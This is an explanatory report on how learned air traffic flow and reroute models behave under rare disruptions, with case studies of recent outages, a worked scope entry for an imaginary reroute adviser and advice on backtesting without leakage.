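# Testing and Overseeing Learned Air Traffic Management and Flight-Routing Models for Rare Disruptions

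## How air traffic is managed and what learned models do in it

Air traffic management means getting many aircraft through the same airspace and onto the same runways without collisions and with as little delay as safety allows. Computers have supported this work for decades, mostly by applying rules that engineers wrote. Some newer software uses learned models, which developers fit to records of past traffic instead of writing explicit rules. These models now forecast how busy a block of airspace will be, estimate how late a flight will leave and suggest other routes. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had extended its AI-assisted tool SMART to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

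Records of past traffic consist mostly of ordinary days. They contain few or no examples of ash clouds, cyber-attacks or failed communications networks to fit a model to, and bad advice may do the most harm during such events. The harm depends on who receives the advice and what they can do with it.

### Who decides what, and how far ahead

Air traffic control keeps individual aircraft safely apart, minute by minute. A controller monitors a sector, a block of airspace small enough for one small team to handle, and gives pilots headings, levels and speeds. Air traffic flow management works hours ahead, balancing the number of flights against the capacity of airspace and airports so that controllers do not receive more aircraft than they can handle. At the airline, a dispatcher chooses the route and departure time and files the flight plan.

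A wrong instruction from a controller can bring two aircraft too close together within minutes. A wrong decision in flow management usually causes delays and cancellations, which are matters of service quality, so evidence that a tool reduces delay does not show that it keeps aircraft apart. Flow management errors can still affect safety by increasing a controller's workload. EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) reserves the word "overload" for cases where a controller reports more traffic than expected, to the point of jeopardising safety.

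In Europe, the Network Manager, a central unit at EUROCONTROL, shares flow management with local flow managers, who generally work in the control centres. The timetable is roughly as follows.

| When | Who | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| A week or more ahead | Network Manager with control centres, airports and airlines | Plans for known events such as air shows, military exercises and big sporting fixtures |
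| Six days to one day ahead | Network Manager and local flow managers | The daily plan: which sectors to open, which traffic measures to prepare |
| Day of operations | Local flow managers and the Network Manager | Changes to the plan for weather, staff shortages, equipment faults and crises |
| Hours before departure | Airline dispatchers | The route and timing in the flight plan |
| Minutes ahead | Controllers | Headings, levels and speeds that keep aircraft apart |

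Most flow management decisions are made on a conference call, where the parties are supposed to agree. According to Pierre, when they cannot, the local flow manager makes the final decision on restricting traffic in their own area. The Network Manager remains responsible for measures that affect several areas, such as a reroute. The United States is more centralised. According to *traffic flow management*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, coordinates traffic flow nationwide, and traffic management units in local facilities report to it.

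### Capacity, demand and the ways of holding traffic back

Capacity is the number of flights that an airport or a block of airspace can handle in a given time. At an airport, it depends on the weather and on which runways are in use. In the air, it depends heavily on how many sectors the control centre can staff. European flow managers use a related figure called the monitoring value, which is the number of flights entering per rolling hour above which they consider intervening. People negotiate this value and change it on days when staff fall ill or equipment breaks. If it is 60 flights an hour until 09:40 and 30 afterwards, the value for the hour from 09:00 is 60 × 40/60 + 30 × 20/60 = 50 flights.

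Demand is the number of flights that airlines want to send through the same place in the same hour. Dalmau, Gascó and colleagues (2024) regard it as more uncertain than capacity. They point out in *Learning to Rank Flight Routes for Improved Air Traffic Demand Predictions* that many airlines wait until a few hours before departure to file flight plans, in order to plan with fresh information. Managers therefore impose measures based on incomplete traffic data.

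When demand exceeds capacity, European managers can open more sectors or split a busy one in two. They can also route flights around or beneath the congested area. If that is not enough, they impose a regulation, which caps the rate at which flights may enter the area. ENAIRE (2026), Spain's air navigation provider, describes regulation as a last resort.

Under a regulation, the central system calculates a take-off time, called a departure slot, for each flight. If managers cap a sector at 28 flights an hour for four hours, the system builds a list of 112 entry slots about two minutes apart and places flights in it, broadly in the order they would have arrived. It then works back from each entry slot to a take-off time. Filing a flight plan counts as requesting a slot, so airlines do not apply separately. OPSGROUP, which publishes guidance for flight operators, warns dispatchers that an outdated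 departure estimate can lead to an unrealistic slot or a suspension.

A new flight plan can take a slot that the system had provisionally assigned to another flight, which is then moved and can displace a third, and so on. The system issues the slot about two hours before the flight is due to leave its stand. After that, other flights cannot normally take it, though the software still checks every minute for an earlier slot. A flight subject to several regulations is given the longest of their delays. A single flight's delay is therefore hard to predict, even for an airline that knows the rules well.

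American practice differs mainly in its names and in who gives the order. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* gives the official definitions. A ground delay programme holds flights at their departure airports because the destination cannot take them all. The command centre assigns each flight an arrival slot and derives its departure time from the expected time en route. A flight with an 18:00 arrival slot and two hours to fly should leave at about 16:00. An airspace flow programme does the same for a congested area of airspace. Reroutes may be voluntary or mandatory.

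A ground stop is a blunter measure that keeps every aircraft meeting some criterion on the ground, for example all departures to San Francisco. It overrides all other measures and normally comes with little or no warning. NBAA, the US business aviation association, notes that traffic managers use ground stops reactively and usually replace them with a ground delay programme when the cause looks likely to last. So in the first hour of a sudden disruption, the main tool requires hardly any forecasting. Forecasts matter again when managers decide how much traffic to let back in, and when.

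### The families of learned models

Learned models have entered this system at several points, and what they take in and give out varies a good deal.

| Family | Input | Output | User | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and demand forecasts | Flight plans, past routes, military activity, aircraft positions | The route a flight will take; flights entering an area | Flow managers, staff planners | In service at some centres; newer designs are research |
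| Capacity forecasts | Weather, runways in use | Flights per hour an airport can handle | Flow managers | Research |
| Delay and regulation forecasts | Slot history of a flight; weather and schedules | Minutes of delay; probability of a regulation | Dispatchers, flow managers | Research |
| Route recommendation | Live traffic and other operational data | A suggested route or traffic measure | Flow managers | In service in the US |
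| Reinforcement learning for conflict resolution | Positions and speeds of nearby aircraft | A change of heading, level or speed | Controllers | Research |

Demand forecasting is the most settled of these uses, and EUROCONTROL's existing tool, PREDICT, is a useful benchmark for it. To forecast a coming Tuesday, PREDICT starts from the archived flights of an earlier Tuesday, usually one or two weeks back, and updates them with airport schedules and a separate forecast for the North Atlantic. The method is crude, but at the end of each day the planning team checks whether an event such as a strike has made that day unfit as a template, and if so, they pick another day. A learned model trained on the whole archive has no such check unless its developers build one.

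Learned models do better on normal traffic. *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction*, a report on doctoral research, gives a route prediction accuracy of 0.896 for a model that learns each airline's habits, against 0.828 for PREDICT, which means about two fifths fewer wrong routes. *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC’s Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021) describes a model at the Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace over part of north-western Europe. The model corrects flight plans towards the paths aircraft actually fly, up to six hours before they arrive, to improve the count of aircraft per sector on the flow manager's display. Santurbano's *Keynote Presentation* lists the same centre's tools as including learned predictions of take-off times, sectors that flights skip and detours caused by military activity.

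The British air navigation provider NATS has used learned models since 2023 to forecast which flights will enter UK airspace, partly to match staffing to traffic. NATS's *The future is now* puts their average accuracy above 95%. That is good for planning staff rosters, but it is little guide to how the models perform on the few days when half the Atlantic traffic goes elsewhere, because a few bad days barely change an average over many.

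Newer research changes the model's inputs. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of every aircraft around an airport, including its position, velocity and some clues to where it is heading, to predict how many aircraft will appear in two surrounding regions over the next 15 minutes. The model is meant to complement flight plans, since aircraft can deviate from their latest planned sector entry even within 15 minutes. It outperformed forecasts extrapolated from past traffic counts, but its data come from one airport between March and October 2025, which is a narrow basis for judging how it would perform in unusual conditions.

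Capacity is harder to learn, partly because nobody observes it directly. An airport that landed 20 aircraft in an hour may have had room for 40. *Modelling the Likelihood of Air Traffic Management Regulations due to Weather* (Dalmau, Attia and Gawinowski) reviews earlier attempts, including one that predicts the peak rate at which an airport has served traffic and uses it as a stand-in for capacity. A forecast that is too high leaves aircraft circling near the destination, and one that is too low holds them on the ground unnecessarily, so some planners look for ground delays that remain tolerable under several capacity forecasts.

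Delay forecasts mostly serve airlines. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict the Evolution of Air Traffic Flow* (Dalmau, Genestier and colleagues, 2021) addresses the moving slots described above. Its neural network takes the sequence of status messages about a regulated flight and predicts the final delay, the spread of likely values and the trend. It predicted the trend correctly three times in four, and at best cut the error by 63% compared with using the displayed delay as the forecast. A dispatcher can use the prediction to decide whether to board passengers or move an aircraft to another stand, but it plays no part in keeping aircraft separated.

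Recommendation software goes beyond forecasting by proposing an action. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* describes one example, SMART, a platform that combines 200 data streams to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights. A model can accurately predict which route an airline will file without showing which route the airline should file.

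Of the families of learned models, reinforcement learning for conflict resolution affects safety most directly. A program tries out instructions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, for example a large penalty when two aircraft come too close and a small one for each needless turn. Over many simulated encounters, it shifts towards instructions that earn higher rewards. It learns only from situations the simulator generates, so its training doesn't cover a situation nobody simulated, just as a forecasting model's training doesn't cover a crisis missing from its data. This use of reinforcement learning is still at the research stage. Santurbano lists ARGOS, a Maastricht project on automated conflict resolution, as under development, though automating the task does not require reinforcement learning.

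### What training optimises

Forecasting models differ in design but developers train nearly all of them towards the same kind of goal. For each past case *i* there are inputs *x*ᵢ (schedules, weather, flight plans) and an outcome *y*ᵢ (a delay, a count, a regulation). The model *f* has adjustable numbers θ, and a loss function *L* measures how wrong each prediction is. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

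$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\ f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Each case has the same weight, 1/*n*, in the average error, so common days dominate it. In a record of 1,000 days with one severe disruption, suppose an adjustment cuts the error by half a minute on each of the 999 ordinary days but adds eight hours to the error on the disrupted day. It removes 499.5 minutes of error in total and adds 480, which lowers the average, so training will favor it. Some loss functions square the error, which gives extreme days more weight, but the model still has only one such day to learn from.

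The weather regulation model from Dalmau and colleagues shows the effect on events that are merely uncommon. They gathered about two million hour-long observations from 46 busy European airports between June 2021 and May 2023, and a weather regulation was active in 1.3% of them. A model that always predicted "no regulation" would be right 98.7% of the time but would miss every regulation.

Their model does much better than that but still misses most weather regulations. On the unfiltered test data for London Heathrow, it scored 0.92 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet it flagged only 34% of the observations in which a weather regulation was in force, and about half of its alarms were false. A lower alarm threshold would catch more regulations but raise more false alarms. Such regulations were in force in about 6% of Heathrow observations, so these results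 concern familiar bad weather, which is far more frequent than any rare disruption.

Cleaning the data can make the imbalance worse. Dalmau and colleagues remove past cases whose recorded outcome looks implausible to a preliminary version of the model, because many of the records are misleading. They reweight the remaining cases to compensate. But an unusual case that was recorded correctly also looks implausible to a model that has seen mostly ordinary hours, so the filter may remove it too. Anyone who wants such a model to cope with rare events should ask to see which cases the filter removed.

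### When new data differ from old

Low average error on past data is a promise about the future only if the future resembles the past. Distribution shift is the term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Probability theory splits the joint pattern of inputs and outcomes into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

P(*x*) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. It changes when an airspace closure pushes hundreds of flights through sectors that normally handle a few dozen. The physics and procedures may stay the same, but the model has to extrapolate to inputs for which it has little or no data. P(*y*|*x*) describes how likely each outcome is for given inputs. It changes when a radar fails, because the centre can then accept only half its usual traffic and delays climb, even though the schedule, weather and flight plans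 look normal.

Software that compares current inputs with the training data can detect a change in P(*x*). It will miss a change in P(*y*|*x*) when the inputs look normal, and the first sign will be wrong forecasts. Which kind of change a disruption causes also depends on which inputs the developers chose. If radar status is an input, a radar failure produces an unfamiliar *x*, which the software can detect, although the model may still predict poorly.

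Real disruptions tend to change both the inputs and what follows from them. European Union law (as published on EUR-Lex) defines a "critical event" as an unusual situation or crisis with a major loss of capacity, a major imbalance between capacity and demand, or a major failure in the flow of information. A loss of capacity changes what happens under a given schedule. A surge in demand changes the inputs, and when information fails, the recorded inputs no longer match the actual traffic.

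Even moving to another continent can make a learned model less accurate. In *Queue Up for Takeoff*, Aghanya, Vu and colleagues (2025) built a model that sorts flights into five bands of arrival delay, using only the 38 data fields that American and European records share. Its accuracy was 0.927 on US data and 0.826 on European data from the same four months of 2022, so the error rate more than doubled. Airports, schedules and rules for holding flights all differ between the two regions, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the drop. It also compares regions rather than isolating a crisis, so the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate of what an ash cloud would do.

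### Past decisions in the data

Another problem is that traffic records show what happened after human managers intervened, and more data of the same kind will not fix this. Suppose 55 flights plan to enter a sector that can take 40 in an hour. The managers impose a regulation, 40 flights enter, and the archive shows a busy but orderly hour. A model trained on such hours learns that 55 planned flights lead to 40 entries and no overload. This forecast is sound as long as managers keep intervening as they did, but using it as a reason to skip the regulation would be dangerous, because all 55 flights could then enter the sector.

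EUROCONTROL's systems keep different measures of traffic separate. Pierre distinguishes demand, counted from the plans that airlines file, from regulated demand, which includes the delays that managers imposed, and from actual counts of aircraft. If a developer trains a model on actual counts without recording which regulations were active, the data mix the traffic with the managers' response to it.

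In symbols, let *a* stand for the action the managers took and π(*a*|*x*) for how often they took it in situation *x*. A model trained on inputs and outcomes alone approximates

$$E[Y \mid x] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, E[Y \mid x, a]$$

which is an average over the managers' past habits. Someone deciding whether to hold traffic needs a different quantity, the outcome that would follow if they took a particular action now. Adding *a* to the inputs does not fully solve this. Managers regulate when they expect trouble, often for reasons that never enter the database, so the hours with and without a regulation differ in more than the regulation.

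Dalmau and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with weather. Operators impose regulations hours ahead, based on a forecast. Some regulations in the archive were imposed for fog that never came, and some hours had no regulation but would have benefited from one, because the need became apparent too late to act. The model therefore estimates how likely operators are to impose a regulation, which is related to whether one is needed but not the same. If an airport happened never to have a regulation during a thunderstorm, the model could also learn to predict that thunderstorms make regulations less likely. To prevent such errors, Dalmau and colleagues force some relationships to run in the direction that experts know to be right, so that, other things equal, worse visibility never lowers the predicted probability of a regulation.

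Simulation is the usual way to estimate what would have happened under a different decision. Staff at the Network Manager use a simulation tool, SIMEX, to try out measures before applying them. A simulator can compare holding traffic with letting it go in the same hour, whereas the archive records only the choice that was made. However, its results depend on assumptions about how airlines and controllers react, and these are the first to become less reliable in a crisis. Managers in a crisis also take actions they have never taken before, and there are no data from which to estimate *E*[*Y*|*x*, *a*] for those actions. Using a recommendation tool causes a further shift, because π(*a*|*x*) changes once managers start to follow its advice. This also changes the relation between inputs and outcomes on which developers trained the tool.

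## Stating what the system is trusted to do and which disruptions it must survive

Before testing a learned model, someone has to write down what they intend to trust it to do. A claim like "the model predicts traffic well" is too vague to test, so the statement should name the task, the user, how much authority the output has, and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

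### Task, user, authority and conditions

The task statement should include a place and a time horizon. A tester can check a task such as "Propose other routes for flights still on the ground that plan to enter these four sectors in one to four hours." The statement should also identify the user, because people act on the same number differently. A flow manager who sees a predicted delay of 50 minutes may consider lifting a restriction, while a dispatcher may postpone boarding.

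The system's authority depends on what happens if the user does nothing. A displayed forecast has no effect by itself, and a suggestion lapses unless someone accepts it. A default takes effect unless someone objects in time, and an automatic action leaves no time to object. Changing a suggestion to a default may take a programmer an afternoon and require no change to the model, but it calls for a new safety assessment because errors that nobody notices will now take effect.

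An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is trusted to work. The term comes from automated driving, where engineers might limit a car to dry motorways in daylight. For a flow model, the conditions cover traffic, weather, staffing, open airspace and the state of the incoming data. Software or a person on shift must be able to check each condition in real time. A suitable condition is "every neighbouring centre has sent aircraft positions within the last minute", but "normal operations" is unsuitable because people often learn only afterwards that operations were not normal.

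It is safer to list the conditions that must hold than the events that rule the system out, since nobody can list every event in advance. However, a range for each condition can permit combinations that the data don't cover. If the statement covers ten conditions and each can be low, medium or high, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Three years of hourly records contain only 26,280 hours, so more than half of the combinations must be missing from the data, although every value in them is permitted. A developer who claims the whole range as the domain should therefore show which combinations the records contain.

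### From a wrong output to its consequence

Hazard analysis traces how a fault could lead to harm. For an advisory model, the analyst starts with a specific wrong output and works out what the user would do with it, how that would change the traffic, and who might catch the error before it causes harm.

If a model forecasts a 20-minute delay for a flight that will actually wait 90 minutes, the dispatcher boards the passengers and they sit on the aircraft for an hour longer than they should. The crew may also run out of legal working hours, and the airline may then have to cancel the flight. This error harms only service quality. An error can affect safety if the dispatcher uses a forecast of airborne holding to decide how much extra fuel to load, because a forecast that is too low could leave an aircraft circling with little fuel in reserve. The same model may produce both forecasts, so the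 statement of what the system is trusted to do should specify the task.

A wrong route recommendation takes longer to do harm but can affect more aircraft. Suppose an advisory model proposes moving 20 flights around a storm into a sector that already expects 35 in the hour and can take 40. The flow manager may notice, the receiving centre may refuse the traffic, or software may warn that the count is too high. If none of these checks works, the sector's controller gets 55 aircraft in an hour and may be overloaded.

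A wrong instruction to an aircraft leaves much less time for correction. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If the instruction puts them at the same level 40 nautical miles apart, they will breach the usual five-mile minimum separation in a little over two minutes. A controller, a conflict alarm or the collision-avoidance equipment on board has to catch the error within that time.

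The analyst can then estimate how often errors get through:

$$H = N \times p_{\text{wrong}} \times p_{\text{accepted}} \times p_{\text{missed}}$$

Here *N* is the number of outputs a day and *p*(wrong) is the share that are harmfully wrong. The other two terms are the share of those errors that users accept and the share of accepted errors that every later check misses. To take invented figures, if the system made 200 recommendations a day, 1% of them were harmfully wrong, users accepted half of those errors and later checks missed a tenth of the accepted ones, there would be 0.1 harmful outcomes a day, or one every ten days.

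In a crisis all three shares are likely to rise together, because the model is on unfamiliar ground and the people checking it are busy. If they rise to 20%, 80% and 50%, there will be 16 harmful outcomes a day. That is 160 times as many as before, although the model has become only 20 times less reliable. An analyst who measures how often staff catch errors on quiet days and assumes the same rate in a crisis will therefore underestimate the risk, possibly by a lot.

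### Classifying disruptions by what changes for the model

A tester needs to know what a disruption changes for the model, whereas news reports classify disruptions by cause, such as weather, strikes or software. An ash cloud and a sudden war may have little in common politically, but both close routes that were normally available in the model's training data.

| What changes | What the model faces | Example | Size |
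|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted airspace | Familiar routes are closed and flights crowd into others | Volcanic ash over Europe, April 2010 | About 100,000 cancellations in eight days |
| Capacity | A familiar schedule, but fewer flights per hour can get through | US controller shortage, November 2025 | A 10% cut in flights announced at 40 airports, later held at 6% |
| Demand | Far more or far fewer flights than in the records | COVID-19, April 2020 | European traffic almost 90% below the year before |
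| Input data | Missing, late or false information | UK flight-plan processing failure, August 2023 | More than 700,000 passengers affected |
| Availability of the system | The model, or its link to users, stops working | US network failure, 13 November 2026 | Instability at 17 of 22 en route centres |

Most real events fall into more than one row. The capacity example began with a government shutdown, during which controllers worked without pay from 3 October to 12 November 2025, according to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order*. As staffing worsened, the FAA (2025) announced a 10% cut in flights at 40 busy airports, then held the cut at 6% in an amended order. The staffing shortage reduced capacity, and the FAA's response reduced demand. A model given the reduced schedule but not the staffing figures would have predicted an easier day than controllers faced.

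In such a table, "survive" can also mean either that the system keeps giving good advice through a disruption or that it detects that it cannot and withdraws cleanly. The statement should set one of these goals for each row. Withdrawal is the only possible goal for the last row, and it is usually the more realistic one for bad data. A cyber-attack that falsifies the data is harder to handle, because the system may not detect any reason to withdraw.

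### The US pilot-notice outage of January 2023

Before a flight, pilots check official notices about hazards such as closed runways and broken navigation equipment. On 11 January 2023 the FAA's system for distributing these notices failed, and the agency halted departures nationwide until about 9 a.m. Eastern time. Some people feared a cyber-attack. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA later found contract workers had deleted critical files. They had been trying to synchronise the live database with its backup.

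Early counts understated the outage's effect. Blaze Media's *Flights nationwide grounded due to FAA system outage* reported more than 4,600 delays and 567 cancellations, based on figures from the tracking company FlightAware. By the end of the day, cancellations had passed 1,300.

A flow model that uses schedules, weather, flight plans and aircraft positions would have received inputs typical of an ordinary winter morning. Nothing in them would have shown that pilots could not get information they needed to fly safely. The model's forecasts could have been quite accurate until the FAA stopped departures, but they would have been irrelevant to that problem.

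A model that also took in the notices could have mistaken a broken feed for a day on which every runway was open, if its developers treated an empty list as "no closures". To tell the two apart, the software would need to record when each feed last updated, separately from its contents. Once flights resumed, managers could have used forecasts of demand at each airport, but the model had almost certainly never encountered a nationwide restart. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) counts only two nationwide stops since the 11 September 2001 attacks, this one and the one in November 2026.

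### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the software that prepares flight plans for British controllers. NATS described the failure in a preliminary report the following month. The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris, and its route contained two waypoints with the same abbreviation, one in North Dakota and one in northern France. When the software tried to extract the UK section of the route, it matched the wrong waypoint and could not build a sensible route. Its designers had programmed it to stop in such cases so that it would not pass bad data to controllers.

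A backup then took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and stopped as well, all within about 20 seconds. According to NATS, the software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering this combination. Controllers' systems already held about four hours of processed plans, which gave engineers some time. When they could not find the fault quickly enough, staff entered plans by hand and managers restricted traffic to what that slow process could support. More than 700,000 passengers were affected, according to the independent review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Designing the software to stop was defensible on safety grounds, but it disrupted service.

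A learned model's input would have depended on its data source. EUROCONTROL's central system had accepted the flight plan and went on accepting others. A model connected to that system would have received normal demand data and, if it assumed normal capacity, might have recommended no restrictions. A model connected to the output of the failed British software would have stopped receiving new plans. Beyond the four hours of stored plans, it could have treated missing plans as an absence of flights and forecast light traffic for the evening.

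The first model would still have been somewhat useful, because managers could have used its forecast to see which flights were coming, provided they could enter the new limit themselves. That limit depended on how fast people could type, which probably no developer had thought to include as an input. Following the second model's advice would have been dangerous, because it erred towards letting more traffic in.

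### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The failure on 13 November 2026 was in the FAA's telecommunications network, which the contractor L3Harris has run since 2002. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) relays the FAA's account. Instability began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Equipment was making roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the ageing network could handle. Engineers traced the attempts to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA found no sign of a cyber-attack.

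According to the FAA's later account, the instability affected 17 of the 22 en route centres, and this is the better figure. The FAA first mentioned only "multiple" centres, and some early summaries attributed a figure of 22 to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy. The ground stop covered the whole country, which may explain the higher figure.

Published counts of cancellations vary more.

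| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Burke | Nearly 10,000 cancellations | The stop and its aftermath |
| FAA, as relayed by Hanson | About 12,462 cancellations | 13 November, including some with other causes |
| The Straits Times, 1 December | More than 18,000 flights "disrupted" | The whole event, with effects lasting three days |
| The Straits Times, 3 December | More than 18,000 cancellations | The whole event |
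| Richardson | Nearly 20,000 cancellations | The event as reported on 17 November |

Much of the gap arises because the reports cover different periods. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) applies the FAA's figure to 13 November alone. The wire report in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) describes three days of delays and cancellations. That report calls the 18,000 flights "disrupted", while The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) calls them cancelled.

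The second description seems more likely. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reported more than 10,000 delays on the Friday. Adding those to the FAA's cancellations gives over 22,000 affected flights on the first day, although some flights may appear in both counts. About 5,500 further cancellations over the weekend would bring the FAA's figure to 18,000, close to the total in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026). The low figure in *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) is smaller than the FAA's count for one day and probably repeats an early tally. A careful writer would cite about 12,500 cancellations on the day, not all due to the stop, and perhaps 18,000 to 20,000 over the whole event.

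These numbers all measure service. The FAA said in *Nationwide Ground Stop* that it had acted "out of an abundance of caution", accepting a huge loss of service to keep aircraft safely separated.

The official explanation became more specific in early December but is still preliminary. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install the El Dorado equipment on 21 October. According to NPR's account of the hearing, the technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring properly. He forced the change through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives "bad installation" as the preliminary root cause.

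A day later Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that monitoring of the network had been inadequate. He also conceded that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company's testing, installation and monitoring.

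The companies give different accounts. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and disputes Duffy's claim that it withheld network logs. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the El Dorado device, says the device worked as configured and was not a router. It also told Burke that it does not make the router for which L3Harris has requested new software. None of these accounts lists SMART as a cause.

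For a flow model, the exact fault matters less than what the network carried. Airways Magazine's *Explained* says the network carried both voice and flight data. A model covering the whole country would probably have received late or partial data from the 17 unstable centres and normal data from the other five. Airline schedules would also have looked normal if they arrived by another path. Aircraft might have seemed to vanish from a sector and then reappear. Unless the software labelled the gaps, a model could have treated them as spare capacity and recommended sending flights there.

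Even perfect advice would have been of little use during the stop, since controllers could not rely on their communications and managers might have struggled to pass the advice on. It would have been useful after 8:15 p.m., when managers had to decide how quickly to release flights. By then the model's record of the previous hours was incomplete, and aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Managers could reasonably have used simple counts of waiting flights at each airport, but a learned recommendation would have needed fresh data and a check against the capacity each centre reported.

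Both American failures followed routine work on live equipment. Hanson adds an earlier case from 2009, in which a misconfigured router delayed 820 flights. Each event is rare in the training data, but the dates of planned maintenance are known in advance, so a scope statement can require extra caution during that work.

### One complete entry

The entry below is for an imaginary reroute adviser at one en route centre. The numbers are invented, and a real centre would set them from its own records.

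| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Propose other routes for flights still on the ground that plan to enter four named sectors one to four hours ahead |
| User | The flow manager on duty at the centre |
| Authority | Suggestion only. It lapses after ten minutes unless the manager accepts it and the receiving centre agrees |
| Outside the task | Flights already airborne; headings, levels and speeds; fuel planning; ground stops |
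| Airspace condition | No unplanned closure affects a route the adviser may propose |
| Capacity condition | Supervisors have confirmed every affected sector's capacity within the past hour, and none is below 70% of its usual value |
| Demand condition | Planned entries are between 50% and 130% of the usual number for that hour and season |
| Data condition | Positions are under a minute old, pilot notices under 15 minutes old, and at least 90% of the usual number of flight plans are on file for that lead time |
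| Availability condition | The adviser answers a test message every 30 seconds, and the centre's flight-plan processing is running automatically |
| Worst credible error | The adviser sends flights into a sector that cannot take them and overloads its controller |
| Switch off at once | Any ground stop covering the centre; an overload report after an accepted reroute; maintenance that unexpectedly affects a data feed; or any condition above failing for two minutes |
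| Who may switch it off | The flow manager or any supervisor, without asking permission |
| Switch on again | All conditions have held for 30 minutes and the manager has confirmed capacities with each supervisor |
| Service evidence | Minutes of delay and cancellations, compared with similar days without the adviser |
| Safety evidence | Overload reports and losses of separation in sectors that received rerouted flights |

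The data condition compares the number of flight plans on file with the usual number at the same lead time, because many airlines file late. If 120 plans are usually on file at 14:00 for the hours from 15:00 to 18:00 and only 84 have arrived, that is 70% of the usual number and the adviser switches off. This condition would have caught the British failure if the model took its data from the failed software. If the model used the European feed, only the condition on automatic processing would have helped, and few people would have thought to write that condition before August 2023. Later failures will expose other gaps, so any supervisor can switch the adviser off without proving that a condition has failed.

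The test message addresses a problem from November 2026. A failed network may be unable to deliver an alarm about its own failure, so the user's screen should treat a missing test message as an alarm. Local managers have the authority to switch the system off because they may be unable to ask the national command centre if voice lines share the failed network.

Strict conditions can withdraw the adviser needlessly. Suppose there are eight checks and each one fails needlessly in 1% of hours. If the failures are independent, at least one check will fail in 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of hours, or nearly two hours a day. Managers who keep losing the tool for no visible reason will press for looser limits or find ways around them. Before agreeing to the conditions, the team should run them over past data and count how often they would have withdrawn the adviser on days when nothing was wrong.

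This entry removes help on the days when help is scarce, which would be a serious loss if the adviser still outperformed experienced staff in those conditions. When recommendations are off, the centre can still show managers raw counts and flight lists, with the age of each feed marked. Recommendations should continue through a given disruption only if there is already evidence that they are better than what managers would do without them. The team can then allow recommendations in more conditions, one at a time, starting with disruptions for which past records exist.

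## Replaying past crises the model has not seen

A backtest runs a model on past events that its developers kept out of training, then compares the output with what happened. It takes little effort because the records already exist, but it is easy to do badly, and most common mistakes make the model look better than it is.

### Setting up the replay

The first step is to split the records by time, so that the model trains on earlier traffic and is tested on later traffic. Many studies split the flights at random. Flights that left the same airport on the same stormy afternoon can then appear in both halves, so the model is partly tested on conditions it saw in training. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Aeolus*, a public dataset of US flights, using seven models and about 288,000 flights from the first half of June 2024. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance, the models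 averaged 0.639 after a random split and 0.582 after a split by time, so the random split inflated their margin over chance by about 70%. Some of the gap may only mean that the last days of the period were harder to predict, but a real user would have faced those days too.

Testers should hold out the whole crisis, from the first sign of trouble to the end of the recovery, at every airport it affected. Splitting the data by time is not enough if the split falls within a crisis. The US network failure of November 2026 lasted under five hours but disrupted flights for three days, so a model trained on Friday's data would already have information about Saturday's disruption. Developers should also avoid using the crisis to make any choices before the final test, such as which inputs to use and when to stop training. Trying 50 versions and keeping the one that did best on a particular crisis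 fits the model to that crisis, even if the training data excluded it.

Leakage occurs when later information gets into a test. At 14:00, a flow manager has only a forecast of the 17:00 weather and the flight plans that airlines have filed so far. *FlightSense* (2026), a platform for predicting flight delays, excludes the data columns that airlines fill in after departure and computes each route's historical delay rate from training data alone. *Deciphering Air Travel Disruptions* (Jatavallabha, Gerlach and Naresh, 2024) includes each aircraft's taxi-in time in its models' inputs. This may help explain a delay afterwards, but a dispatcher could not use it to predict one because it is unknown until the aircraft has landed. The best protection is to store every value with the time it was received and let the replay read only what had been received by the moment of prediction. Many archives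 overwrite old forecasts and flight plans, so a team that wants to replay the next crisis may need to start saving them now.

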